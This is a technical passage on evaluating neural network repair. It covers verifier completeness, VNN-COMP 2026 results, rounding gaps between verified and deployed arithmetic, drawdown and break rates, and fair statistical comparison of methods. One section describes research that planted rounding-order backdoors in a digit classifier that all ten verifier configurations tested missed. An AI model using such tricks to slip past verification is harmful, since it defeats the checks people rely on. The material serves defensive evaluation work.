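An incomplete verifier's result depends on both how robust the network is and how tightly the verifier can bound its outputs. This is why, in the toy network, interval bounds verified the edit to 0.2 but not the better edit to 0.4.

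On the CIFAR-100 problems in VNN-COMP 2026, SuperSimple, whose bounds are incomplete, proved none of the 200 specifications, while αβ-CROWN proved 127 by splitting. Someone who checked only with SuperSimple would have reported a certified efficacy of 0%, when the real figure was at least 63.5%. The gap is extreme because the benchmark's creators had removed the images that plain linear bounds could prove.

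The choice of verifier matters when a repair method itself optimises bounds. A network trained to have tight interval bounds will do well under an interval verifier, while an equally robust network produced without using such bounds may do badly. Maleki and Adibi describe this as a misalignment between training and verification, and it contributed to the differences between verifiers on their MNIST network.

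A complete verifier with a long time limit removes most of this bias. Running several verifiers also helps, but one faulty verifier can then add false proofs to the total.

### What verifiers could decide in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 had 13 tools and 3,373 problems in its main track. αβ-CROWN won, deciding 94% of the problems with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. However, nearly a third of the problems came from one set of tiny text classifiers, and results vary a great deal between sets. The table gives αβ-CROWN's results on a machine with a 24 GB graphics processor.

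| Problem set | Parameters | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft networks (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Fully connected image classifiers (CORA) | 0.6–1.1 million | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
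| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Complete verification now works on networks far larger than the hundreds of neurons that Ma and colleagues cite for solver-based tools, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. αβ-CROWN proved every VGG16 problem, though some of those let only a single pixel vary. It left 77 of the 200 transformer problems undecided at a radius of 1/255, on networks nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGG16.

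These shares do not carry over directly to a repair set, because several benchmarks leave out easy images. Kaulen proposed another set of problems and provides unfiltered figures. He ran αβ-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Between 1.3% and 14.3% of the images remained undecided, depending on the network. The largest undecided share was for a wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, where αβ-CROWN certified 60.3% of the images and ran out of time on 14.3%.

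All six networks were trained with methods that make bounds tight, so verification would probably leave more balls undecided for an ordinary classifier. Repairs that minimize the weight change may make verification harder still, because they tend to leave margins only just large enough.

Repair sets, however, are small. The 1,433 undecided images of the wide network took about 400 hours of computation, but 100 balls at the same time limit take at most 28 hours. That is practical for a final check, but too long to repeat in every round of a repair loop.

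What a tool can decide also depends on its user's skill. The contestants chose the settings of their own tools, often for each set of problems, so a newcomer running the defaults should expect fewer proofs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, decided 2,637 problems without such tuning.

### Wrong answers and independent checks

Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty in the main track. αβ-CROWN and CORA had one each, nnenum 58, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955. These numbers include both wrong verdicts and missing or invalid counterexamples, so we can't tell from them how many proofs were false. Agate's author, for example, reports a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second and had no penalties.

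False proofs can also go unnoticed. When two tools disagreed, the organisers accepted the proof unless the tool reporting a violation supplied a valid counterexample. On the transformer problems, ACT reported proofs for all 200 specifications, 77 more than αβ-CROWN. The benchmark's creators had already removed most images with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. Nobody refuted ACT's answers, so it received full marks. But ACT received ten penalties on other problems, and a cautious user would want another tool to confirm the extra proofs.

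Repaired networks need independent checking for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary verification. ProRepair changes the weights until its bounds show that every ball is robust, and PREPARED solves for weights that satisfy its bounds. If the code that computes the bounds contains an error, the method may find weights that pass because of that error, and running the same code again would not reveal it.

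The second verifier should therefore share as little code with the repair tool as possible. ProRepair takes its bounds from the auto_LiRPA library, which αβ-CROWN also builds on, so αβ-CROWN is only a partly independent check. PyRAT and CORA would be better choices because they bound each layer's values differently, by enclosing them in zonotopes.

It also helps to verify the saved file instead of the network in memory, because the export may have lost a scaling step or left out an edit. The contest's tools read networks in the ONNX format and specifications in the VNN-LIB language.

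A VNN-LIB specification file must describe the counterexamples, not the desired behaviour. For a digit classifier, the condition should be that at least one of the nine rival classes scores higher than the correct one. If the nine comparisons are joined with "and" instead of "or", the verifier searches for an input where all nine rivals score higher at once, and it may report that a ball full of errors is robust. A simple test is to run the same files on the unedited network, where the verifier should report a violation in every ball with a known counterexample.

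Ladner and colleagues name proof output as a longer-term goal for the contest. A verifier would have to write its proof in a form that a separate program can check, so users would no longer need to trust the verifier itself.

### Proofs over real numbers and the deployed arithmetic

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so each operation may round its result, and the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, working from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

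Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but only to ensure that their bounds enclose the network's output in exact real arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that such bounds may fail to enclose the output the deployed network computes. Interval bounds are guaranteed to enclose this computed output if the verifier uses the same order of additions, precision and rounding as the deployed network. That guarantee is lost if the order is unknown or varies between runs, as it often does on parallel hardware.

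Szász and colleagues demonstrated the problem by planting backdoors in a digit classifier. One of the planted neurons adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic the result is 512, but it is 0 if 2⁵³ is added before the ones, because rounding then discards each 1. A result of 0 switches on the backdoor, which makes the classifier mislabel nearly every digit.

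With a similar neuron, the network's accuracy on a graphics processor running PyTorch was 0.11% when it classified one image at a time and 98.11% when it classified images in batches of ten. The researchers tested ten verifier configurations, including versions of β-CROWN, a predecessor of αβ-CROWN. All ten missed both the backdoor with 512 ones and another triggered by a change of precision.

This proves that the gap exists, which matters most when the weights come from an untrusted source. It doesn't show how often rounding breaks a non-malicious repair. The researchers designed the neurons to exploit rounding, and the neuron with 512 ones did not fire in any of the eight environments they tried. But repaired networks are more exposed to rounding errors than most, because a solver that minimises the weight change stops as soon as the worst margin reaches γ. Some edits also contain very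 large weights, like those that failed in 16-bit arithmetic in Nusrat and Nusrat's study.

*Spec2Weights* gives a bound on rounding error that a repairer can compare with the proved margin. Let e_ℓ be the largest possible error in each output of layer ℓ, with e₀ = 0. Then

e_ℓ = |W_ℓ| e_{ℓ−1} + g(|W_ℓ|(|h_{ℓ−1}| + e_{ℓ−1}) + |b_ℓ|),

where h_{ℓ−1} is the input to the layer, g = nu/(1 − nu), u = 2⁻²⁴, and n is the number of inputs to each neuron plus one. The first term carries forward the error from earlier layers, and the second adds the rounding in the current one. For a whole ball, the verifier's bounds can supply the largest value of |h_{ℓ−1}|. If the margin is larger than the errors of the two competing logits added together, 32-bit arithmetic gives the same label in every order of addition.

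In the toy network with both weights set to 0.4, the two errors add up to about 0.0000002. The proved margin of 0.02 is roughly 100,000 times larger, so the proof still holds. The error bound grows with network size. With 784 inputs instead of two, g rises from about 0.0000002 to 0.00005, and each later layer can amplify the error. In a deep network, the bound may exceed the margin even if the actual rounding error is tiny.

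The bound assumes standard 32-bit arithmetic or better throughout. It does not hold if the software uses 16-bit numbers, TF32 (a reduced-precision mode of some graphics processors) or certain fast convolution algorithms. A network with quantised weights needs a separate proof.

Szász and colleagues offer no practically sound verifier. They expect one to require strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a fixed and known order of operations. They also mention the alternative of fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit. Until such a verifier exists, a final attack should run on the deployed implementation, with its real hardware, precision and batch size. The attack can expose failures that a proof over the real numbers leaves out, though it can't prove that none exist.

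Rounding also affects what counts as a counterexample. Since 2026, the contest's organisers have run each submitted input through a fixed version of the ONNX software and required the input to lie exactly within the permitted region. If the output breaks the specification only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. A repair with a margin of 0.00001 would fall within that tolerance.

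### What to report about the check

A reader can judge the efficacy of a repair if its authors state:

- how many specifications were in the repair set before the edit, and what happened to runs that returned no network
- how many of them the check proved, refuted and left undecided, both before and after the edit
- which attack they ran on the edited network, with its number of steps and restarts, and whether the repair had used the same attack
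- which verifier they used, in which version, whether it is complete, and with what time limit and hardware
- whether the verifier shares its bound-computing code with the repair method
- which saved file the verifier read, including any scaling or quantisation
- the smallest proved margin and, where available, a bound on the rounding error
- the precision, software, hardware and batch size of the deployed network, and the result of an attack on it in that setting

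## Measuring lost accuracy and the reach of the repair

Efficacy means little unless the evaluator also measures how the edit changed accuracy on ordinary inputs and how far the correction extends beyond the listed balls.

### Accuracy, drawdown and break rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network labels correctly. Drawdown is clean accuracy before the repair minus clean accuracy after it, so it is negative when the repair raises clean accuracy. Drawdown measures only the net effect, because inputs that the repair corrects offset inputs that it causes the network to mislabel.

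Suppose the original network labels C of N test inputs correctly. The edit makes L of those C labels wrong and corrects M labels that were wrong before. Accuracy goes from C/N to (C − L + M)/N. The table compares two repairs of a network that labeled 9,000 of 10,000 test inputs correctly before the edit.

| Measure | Formula | 300 broken, 280 mended | 20 broken, 0 mended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after repair | (C − L + M)/N | 89.8% | 89.8% |
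| Drawdown | (L − M)/N | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Break rate | L/C | 3.3% | 0.2% |

If each test input stands for one user's case, the first repair made things worse for 300 users and the second for 20, although both have the same drawdown. New errors can also be more dangerous than old ones. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doctors who are used to an older diagnostic model and may misdiagnose a patient when the updated model makes an error that the old one did not.

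Drawdown is also noisy when many labels change. Its standard error is roughly √(L + M)/N, which is 0.24 points for the first repair and 0.04 for the second. On this test set, the first repair's drawdown is indistinguishable from zero, even though that repair broke 15 times as many answers as the second.

Papers use different denominators. Ishimoto and colleagues define the break rate as above, while You and colleagues divide L by all N test inputs and call the result the negative flip rate, which would be 3.0% for the first repair. A published formula may also differ from the calculation used. You and colleagues also define their repair rate as a share of all test inputs, yet they report a rate above 70% for a digit classifier that was wrong on only 2.1% of them, so they must have divided by the number of inputs that were originally wrong.

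Two repairs with similar break rates may break different inputs. Ishimoto and colleagues ran their search tool, REPTRAN, five times on each set of errors and counted the test inputs that one method broke in every run and its rivals did not. For three CIFAR-100 classes that the network often failed to recognise, the count was 19 for REPTRAN and 199 for PRoViT's combination of fine-tuning and linear programming, although the two methods' break rates imply similar total numbers of broken inputs. The researchers attribute the gap to REPTRAN's more localised edits. Another likely reason is that a random search breaks different inputs each time, so few break in all five runs. An evaluator should therefore list the broken inputs for the exact network that will be deployed.

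### Damage to single classes

Averaging over classes can hide damage in the same way. Let R_c be the accuracy on class c after the repair minus the accuracy before it, and let w_c be that class's share of the test set. The change in overall accuracy is Σ w_c R_c. In a balanced test set with 100 classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points, and a 25-point gain in another class cancels that drop.

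*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a repair on CIFAR-100 that cut a backdoor's success rate to 0.05% and raised clean accuracy by 0.72 points, averaged over three runs. In each run, however, the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy.

The worst-class loss is partly due to chance, because it is the largest of many noisy numbers. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class. If the edit randomly caused an average of ten new errors per class and corrected ten old ones, the worst class would typically lose about 11 points. The actual loss was at least 24 points in all three runs, well above that. The worst class is a much less reliable measure on ImageNet, whose validation set has 1,000 classes with only 50 images each. Song and colleagues also report a summary of the losses in the worst-hit classes, which depends less on any single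 class.

The repairs damaged classes other than the backdoor's target, and these classes differed from one repair to another. Checking only the classes in the repair set would therefore miss some of the damage. The pattern may differ for repairs of ε-balls rather than backdoors, but a per-class check needs no additional data.

### Why late edits can spread damage

Every input passes through the last layer, so an edit computed for a few balls affects all inputs. For an input with features h, suppose the edit changes the difference between the correct class's weights and a rival's by Δd, and the difference between their biases by Δb. The correct class's lead over that rival then changes by

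Δd·h + Δb.

A correctly classified input becomes misclassified if the edit eliminates the correct class's lead in score over any other class. Changing the biases shifts the lead between two given classes by the same amount on every input. Changing the weights shifts it in proportion to the input's features, which inputs of many classes share.

In the two-class example from the last-layer program, the smallest repair pushed every input towards the repaired class by h₂/6. For the clean input, with h₂ = 1.0, the push was about 0.17, which exceeded its margin of 0.1 and changed its label. With a margin of 0.2, it would have kept its label. The loss of accuracy depends on how many clean inputs have small margins in the direction of the push.

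Ma and colleagues explain heavy damage in terms of preimages. The preimage of a class is the set of all feature vectors that the classifying layers assign to that class. Editing only these layers moves the borders between preimages but not the features. If a counterexample's features lie deep inside the wrong preimage, the border has to move a long way to bring them into the right one. It may then also move past the features of many clean inputs, so that the network no longer separates their classes.

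They illustrate this with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions and is designed to keep similar ones close together. In the original network, the classes formed well-separated clusters. After the APRNN backdoor repair that lowered accuracy by nearly 40 points, the clusters had merged, although the extracted features were unchanged. After ProRepair's edit to the feature extractor, the clusters remained separate.

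This is a single case study, and t-SNE does not preserve distances, so the pictures are weak evidence on their own. The geometric argument is sound, but it applies to edits that move the borders a long way, which not every late-layer edit has to do. If the counterexamples lie just across a border, a late edit may do little harm. That could be why PRoViT's last-layer program had a drawdown of only 0.01 points on one vision transformer, although nobody seems to have measured how far the borders moved.

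### The size of the weight change

The formula for the change in the lead also implies that if no feature exceeds H in absolute value, the lead changes by at most H‖Δd‖₁ + |Δb|, where ‖Δd‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Δd. Any input whose lead over every rival exceeds this limit keeps its label. A small enough edit therefore cannot do much damage, which justifies minimising its size.

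A larger edit does not necessarily do more damage. Doubling the whole last layer, for example, leaves every label the same. In the two-class example, a total change of 0.17 broke the clean input, while a change of 1.11, computed with that input in the preservation set, kept it correct because it moved the weights in a better direction. In earlier layers, the size of an edit is an even weaker guide to the damage, since later layers can amplify a small change or cancel a large one.

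The number of edited weights is no better a measure of how many correct answers a repair will break. REPTRAN changed 472 weights and broke 1.5% of the correct answers on average. When Ishimoto and colleagues applied the same search to 472 randomly chosen weights, it broke 0.2%. Arachne also broke 0.2%, but changed about 11 weights. Weights that can correct an error strongly influence the output, so changing them also puts more correct answers at risk.

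The size of an edit still gives some indication of how many correct answers it will break. In their study, You and colleagues observed that methods that change a network more tend to break more answers. One retraining method corrected 36% of the errors and had a negative flip rate of 12%, while a method that strictly limits its changes broke no answers but corrected very few errors. However, they classed the edits by how the methods work and did not measure the weight changes.

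The share of ordinary inputs on which the original and edited networks give different answers is a better substitute for drawdown when labelled test data are scarce. It requires no labels, and it is never smaller than the share of inputs whose answers the edit changed from right to wrong, since the networks differ on all of those inputs. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues used the same comparison for the aircraft networks.

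### How far the correction reaches

Nawas and colleagues define generalisation as accuracy on the generalisation set after the repair minus accuracy before it. Ma and colleagues report only the accuracy after the repair, which is misleading without the starting value. On one digit-recognition network, ProRepair reached 94.7% on new images crossed by a dotted line and 81.9% on new foggy images. The original network scored 94.2% on the dotted lines and 23.2% on the fog, so the gains were 0.5 and 58.7 percentage points.

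For local robustness, the equivalent measure uses balls around new inputs:

generalisation = share of new balls satisfied after the repair − share satisfied before it.

Chi and colleagues designed their method to correct the given adversarial inputs, make the network robust throughout the balls those inputs came from, and extend robustness to as many other inputs in the dataset as possible while keeping accuracy. A proof that the repaired network is robust throughout every one of those balls shows that the first two aims were met, but gives no evidence about the third.

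A correction may also work against other attacks or at larger radii. Ben Hmida and colleagues tested other attacks and found that their edits worked best against the attack they were designed for, with partial gains against others. A proof for a ball already covers every attack inside it, so transfer between attacks matters for balls without a proof and for changes that leave the ball, such as rotations or larger perturbations.

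In the toy network, a perturbation of size ε can change the difference between x₁ and x₂ by up to 2ε. The original network's threshold for B is a difference of 0.1, so it is robust at (0.5, 0.5) for radii below 0.05. Setting both weights into B to 0.4 raises the threshold to 0.25 and extends the robust radius to 0.125. The repair holds slightly beyond the specified radius of 0.1 but fails at 0.15. It works equally well at new inputs such as (0.2, 0.2), because they have the same features as (0.5, 0.5). Testing a real network at several radii, before and after the edit, would show where its repair stops working.

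### Repairs that work like a look-up table

The look-up table in Tao and colleagues' comparison had no drawdown and no generalisation, because a new image almost never matches a stored one exactly. A program could extend this approach to whole balls by checking whether an input lies within ε of a stored image, returning the stored label if it does, and running the original network otherwise. If no balls with different labels overlap, this program satisfies every listed specification and changes nothing outside the balls. Measuring only efficacy and drawdown would not distinguish such a table from a network that has learned something general, so a comparison also needs to measure generalisation.

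Ma and colleagues describe REASSURE's patches as essentially a look-up table. In tests on a digit-recognition network with 15 types of image corruption, REASSURE left clean accuracy at 96.29% and raised average accuracy on new corrupted images from 75.26% to 75.39%. Accuracy on new images did not change for ten of the 15 types.

PatchPro, which adds one patch per ball, is designed to avoid this limitation. For an input outside every repaired ball, a heuristic selects patches and adds their outputs to the original network's. A patch can therefore help with new inputs, but it can also change the label of an ordinary test image, so zero drawdown is no longer guaranteed.

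Constraint solving can involve a similar trade-off. Usman and colleagues found that requiring a repair to keep more clean inputs correct reduced the loss of clean accuracy but also tended to reduce accuracy on poisoned and adversarial test images. Evaluations therefore need to measure drawdown and generalisation on the same edited network, because results taken from different settings of the method would not describe any one repair.

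### Robustness lost around other inputs

An edit can leave a test input correctly labelled and still move the decision boundary closer to it. In the toy network, the outside input (0.7, 0.3) has label B before and after the 0.4 edit. Its difference is 0.4, so the original network is robust at this input for radii below 0.15. The edit lowers that limit to 0.075. This loss does not affect clean accuracy or the break rate, because the input is still labelled correctly.

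The edit only moved a boundary that lies between the two inputs, so the robust radius at (0.5, 0.5) grew by 0.075 and the radius at (0.7, 0.3) shrank by the same amount. The two radii add up to 0.2 wherever the boundary lies between the inputs. At ε = 0.09, the 0.4 edit makes the second ball fail, unlike the weights of 0.5 described earlier. In networks with more dimensions, a boundary can change shape as well as position, so the loss need not equal the gain.

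In another small example, from *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022), a network with eight neurons had learned to label four points at the corners of a square. Repairing the network in a neighbourhood around one corner changed the decision boundaries considerably, because the solver's formula left many parameters free. Measuring accuracy on only the four points can detect very little of such a change.

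Larger experiments also found that repair can weaken robustness. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Based Neural Network Repair*, report that existing repair methods can weaken adversarial robustness or leave accuracy unbalanced across classes. They designed INNER to avoid both problems. A later study by You and colleagues tested INNER among 16 methods, measuring how often an attack succeeded before and after each repair. INNER reduced the attack's success rate by 11% in relative terms on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 23%, to 99.7%, on MNIST. HUDD, which retrains a network on representative failures, weakened robustness on all five datasets. The researchers suggest that it overfitted to the few failing samples it used.

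Those repairs targeted ordinary misclassifications, so their results do not show how often repairing ε-balls has this effect. But they show that the same method can strengthen one network and weaken another, so each network needs its own measurement, even when the method has worked well on another dataset.

Some results are more favourable. *ArchRepair* (2021) repaired an image classifier for one type of corruption at a time and found no loss of accuracy on clean images or other corruptions. Repairing for fog even improved performance on other corruptions. But the study measured average accuracy on fixed sets of altered images, and that average could rise even if the worst point in many ε-balls became worse.

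An evaluator can measure the loss directly by drawing test inputs from outside the repair set and running the same attack and verifier on their balls before and after the edit. It is best to count the balls that lost robustness separately from those that gained it, for the same reason that the break rate is useful alongside drawdown. If 40 of 500 balls go from proved to violated and 45 go the other way, the total improves by one percentage point, but 40 inputs have lost protection. A ball that goes from proved to undecided belongs in a third count, because the edit may only have loosened its bounds.

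## Setting up a fair comparison between repair methods

Efficacy, drawdown and generalisation describe a single edited network. To show that one repair method is better than another, a researcher has to run both under the same conditions, so that only the method can explain any difference in their results. In an interview study cited by You et al., practitioners lacked confidence in repair methods, partly because researchers had tested them on different data and in different set-ups.

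### Conditions to hold constant

Each method should start from the same saved network, because the starting point can reverse a ranking. *AIREPAIR* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compared three repair tools on two networks with the same 34-layer design. On the CIFAR-10 network, which had 91% accuracy before repair, DL2 had the best effect on accuracy, followed by Apricot and then DeepRepair. On the CIFAR-100 network, which started at 44%, the order was reversed.

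Tools written for different software libraries need converted copies of the network. You et al. checked that conversion left each network's performance unchanged. For local robustness, comparing the logits as well is safer, since two networks can have the same accuracy but different margins.

All methods should also receive the same balls, labels and radii. Point-wise methods can't take a ball as input, so the researcher has to supply counterexamples. If these methods get one fixed list but are evaluated on whole balls, the result will mostly reflect the lack of a verification loop. It is fairer to run every point-wise method in the same loop, where one attack and one verifier supply new counterexamples until time runs out.

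Repair methods differ in how much clean data they need. Ma and colleagues gave I-REPAIR and SEAM, another gradient method, extra clean images equal to 1% of the training set, and also tried 2% and 5%. ProRepair does not use these extra images. Every method should have access to the same pool of clean images, and the researcher should state how many each one used. A method that needs none has an advantage when clean data are scarce, but this may not matter when they are plentiful.

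Running every method on identical hardware can be unfair, because linear-program solvers usually run on ordinary processor cores, while gradient descent benefits from a graphics card. In VNN-COMP, Ladner and colleagues let each team choose among rented machines of equal cost, including one with 64 virtual cores and no graphics card and another with 32 virtual cores and a 24 GB card. The organisers also measured each tool's start-up delay on trivial networks and adjusted the time limits to account for it. A fair comparison also needs a stated memory limit, because a method that runs out of memory may return nothing. In some of Ma and colleagues' tests, PRDNN failed because it needed more than 256 GB of memory.

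The time limit should cover the whole repair, including fault localisation, failed attempts and tuning. On CIFAR-10, You and colleagues recorded 49 seconds for the fastest of their 16 methods and 227 hours for the slowest. The fastest could have run more than 16,000 times in 227 hours, so it makes sense to allow the time left over from a fast method to be used for tuning it.

Each method needs the same tuning budget, for example 30 trials scored on the validation set. Trying more settings raises the best score even if no setting is really better, as Pasichnyk's test of 35 sets of layers showed. Published default settings need no further tuning, but using them favours methods whose designers chose the defaults on similar networks. You et al. used defaults, and first reproduced each method's published results to check that their copy worked. They left out 19 of 36 methods because they could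 not reproduce or adapt them.

Every edited network should be checked at the end by the same verifier, with the same time limit. If each tool were scored by its own verifier, the scores would depend on the quality of the verifier as well as the quality of the edit. Verifier quality strongly affected ProRepair's success count. Complete tools can each use their own verifier during the repair, but a comparison of editing rules should use the final verifier there too.

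### Fixing the layers or letting each method choose

A fair comparison can either require every method to edit the same layers or let each method choose its own. If the layers are the same, a difference in results comes from how the methods compute the edit. Letting each method choose its layers compares the complete tools that a user would run.

The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of method. Ben Hmida and colleagues applied DeepProv to one layer of a digit classifier at a time. Accuracy under the FGSM attack rose from 5.3% to 63.7% when they applied it to layer 0, but only to 10.8% when they applied it to layer 1. Clean accuracy was also higher with layer 0. If two papers applied the same method to different layers, readers could easily mistake the effect of the layer for a difference between methods.

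The number of edited weights raises the same problem. In the comparison described earlier, where REPTRAN had a large lead over Arachne, each tool used settings that should suit it, with REPTRAN editing 472 weights and Arachne about 11. Ishimoto and colleagues then let a modified Arachne edit 472 weights as well. The two tools were almost level on a score that combines repaired and broken inputs, where 1 is perfect. REPTRAN scored 0.914 on CIFAR-100 and 0.814 on TinyImageNet, and the modified Arachne scored 0.908 and 0.811. REPTRAN is the better tool as supplied, but most of its lead seems to come from editing more weights rather than choosing them better.

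Requiring every tool to edit the same layers can put some at a disadvantage. Ishimoto and colleagues made PRoViT edit the same block as REPTRAN, although PRoViT was designed for the last layer. This isolates the editing algorithm, but it is weak evidence of how PRoViT performs as users would run it. Some pairs of methods also have few editable layers in common. ProRepair, for example, trains the feature extractor, so it cannot be included in a comparison restricted to the last layer.

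Researchers should ideally report both the fixed and the free comparison. In the fixed comparison, they can run every method on the last layer, then on the layer before it, and list the methods that cannot edit each layer. In the free comparison, each method's layers are chosen using validation data, and the time spent choosing them counts towards that method's time limit. Researchers should state who chose the layers and how. Ma and colleagues, for instance, searched for the best-performing layer for PRDNN and APRNN but chose ProRepair's layer by a fixed rule based on network size.

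### Baselines

The unedited network supplies the starting value that each measure needs.

Plain last-layer fine-tuning is a baseline for judging whether a specialised method is worth its extra complexity. It should run in the same counterexample loop as the other methods and have the same tuning budget, since a poor learning rate can make fine-tuning look far worse than it is. If a method also resumes training on the full training set, as SpecRepair does, another baseline should continue ordinary training for the same time without the specifications.

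Comparing a repair with random edits of equal size shows how much the method's choices contribute. One control picks the same number of weights at random and runs the method's own search on them, which tests the fault localisation. Ishimoto and colleagues' search corrected 8.3% of the targeted errors when it used 472 randomly chosen weights, and 74.7% when it used the weights that REPTRAN selected. Another control changes the weights by the same total amount in a random direction, which tests whether the direction of the edit matters.

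In the toy network, the 0.4 edit lowers both weights into B from 1 to 0.4, a Euclidean change of about 0.85. The ball is robust when both weights are below 0.5, so each has to fall by more than 0.5. The changes of length 0.85 that achieve this span about 18 of the 360 degrees, so a random edit of equal size would repair the ball about 5% of the time. With thousands of weights the chance is usually far lower, but a researcher should still draw many random edits and report how often they succeed.

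In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) studied tools that repair a network's architecture and training settings instead of its weights. They found that a random search baseline often did better than the most advanced repair tool from software engineering.

### Comparing methods that trade efficacy against accuracy

Drawdown is easy to compare between methods that reach the same efficacy. Chi and colleagues repaired a TinyImageNet classifier on 500 adversarial inputs, and both TRADES and PatchPro corrected all of them. The drawdown was 46.8 points for TRADES and 0.0 for PatchPro. CARE had a drawdown of only 0.1 points, but it corrected none of the inputs, so its low drawdown does not count in its favor.

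Usually one method repairs more balls and also does more damage. In that case, the researcher should run each method at several values of the setting that controls this trade-off, and plot efficacy against drawdown. The setting could be the weight λ on the clean inputs for gradient editing, the penalty on slack for a linear program with slack variables, or the number of weights that may change for a search. A few trial runs will show whether the setting has any effect. Ishimoto and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for the constant that balances repaired against preserved inputs and found no significant change in either outcome, whereas changing the number of weights had a large effect.

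Suppose two methods give these results:

| Setting | A: efficacy | A: drawdown | B: efficacy | B: drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 60% | 0.5 points | 50% | 0.2 points |
| Default | 75% | 1.0 points | 70% | 0.6 points |
| Strong | 90% | 3.0 points | 80% | 2.0 points |

At their default settings, A repairs more balls and B does less damage, so these results don't show which method is better. We can estimate drawdown at equal efficacy by joining each method's points with straight lines. B is better at 70% efficacy, where its drawdown is 0.6 and A's is about 0.8, but A is better at 80%, where its drawdown is about 1.7 and B's is 2.0. The curves cross at an efficacy of about 72%, and none of B's settings reaches 90%. Values between the points weren't measured on real networks, so each method is worth running again at a setting that comes close to the efficacy of interest.

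A linear program without slack gives only one point on the plot, at 100% efficacy, so other methods can be compared with it directly only if they also reach 100%. The plot should show the test results for every setting. A researcher who wants to recommend a single setting should choose it using the validation data.

A single combined score can hide the trade-off between fixing errors and introducing new ones. Ishimoto and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the repair rate and one minus the break rate. At a repair rate of 90%, raising the break rate from 1% to 5.7% lowers this score by about as much as cutting the repair rate to 86%. On their CIFAR-100 test set, the higher break rate would add about 430 newly misclassified images, while the lower repair rate would leave fewer than two more images unrepaired, because each type of error had at most 42 test examples.

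### Counting failures and timeouts

A run fails if the method crashes, runs out of time or memory, or reports that it found no solution. Leaving failed runs out of the averages favors methods that fail on the hard cases. For example, suppose methods A and B each attempt 20 repairs, 15 easy and five hard. If A fails on the five hard repairs and B completes all 20, A's average can look better because it covers only the easy repairs.

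| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful repairs | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Drawdown on the 15 easy repairs | 1.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Drawdown on the five hard repairs | 5.0 points | No network |
| Average over the method's own successes | 2.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Average with failures counted as the unedited network | 2.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Average over repairs that both completed | 1.0 points | 1.5 points |

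B has the lower average drawdown over its own successes, although A had the lower drawdown on every repair that both completed. Scoring each failure as the unedited network is right for efficacy, but it makes the bias in drawdown worse, because an unedited network has lost no accuracy. The researcher should therefore report efficacy over all 20 attempts, drawdown over the repairs that both methods completed, and the number of failures by cause. A's five hard repairs should be reported separately, because a drawdown of 5.0 points may be too high to accept.

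Leaving timeouts out of an average can change a comparison substantially. PRoViT's linear program ran out of time on five of Ishimoto and colleagues' 18 repair tasks. On the other 13, its repair rate was on average 1% higher than REPTRAN's. Counting the five timeouts as no repair would make it 27% lower on average.

Averaging running time over completed runs favours a method that completes only the quick ones, so it is better to plot the number of repairs each method has completed against time.

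A tool may also report success when its network fails the final check. This is worse than a reported failure, because the user may deploy the network. VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for a timeout and −150 for a wrong answer. A repair comparison should list false reports of success separately, though it doesn't need to use the same scores.

### A paired test on 100 specifications

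Suppose methods A and B each repair the same network on the same 100 specifications, and the final verifier gives these results:

| | B fixes it | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A fixes it | 65 | 15 |
| A does not | 5 | 15 |

A's efficacy is 80% and B's is 70%. McNemar's test uses only the 20 specifications on which the methods differ. If the methods were equally good, each of these would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a fair coin toss. The chance of five or fewer heads in 20 tosses is 21,700/1,048,576, or about 0.021. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in B's favour gives p = 0.041.

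An unpaired test, which treats the results as 80 successes out of 100 and 70 out of a different 100, would give p ≈ 0.10. Pairing helps because the 80 specifications on which the methods agree add no noise. An approximate 95% confidence interval for A's lead is 1.5 to 18.5 percentage points, so A could be barely better or much better.

The exact test tends to give p-values that are too large. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a version called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result in each direction. Here it gives p = 0.027. The researcher should choose between the two versions before seeing the results.

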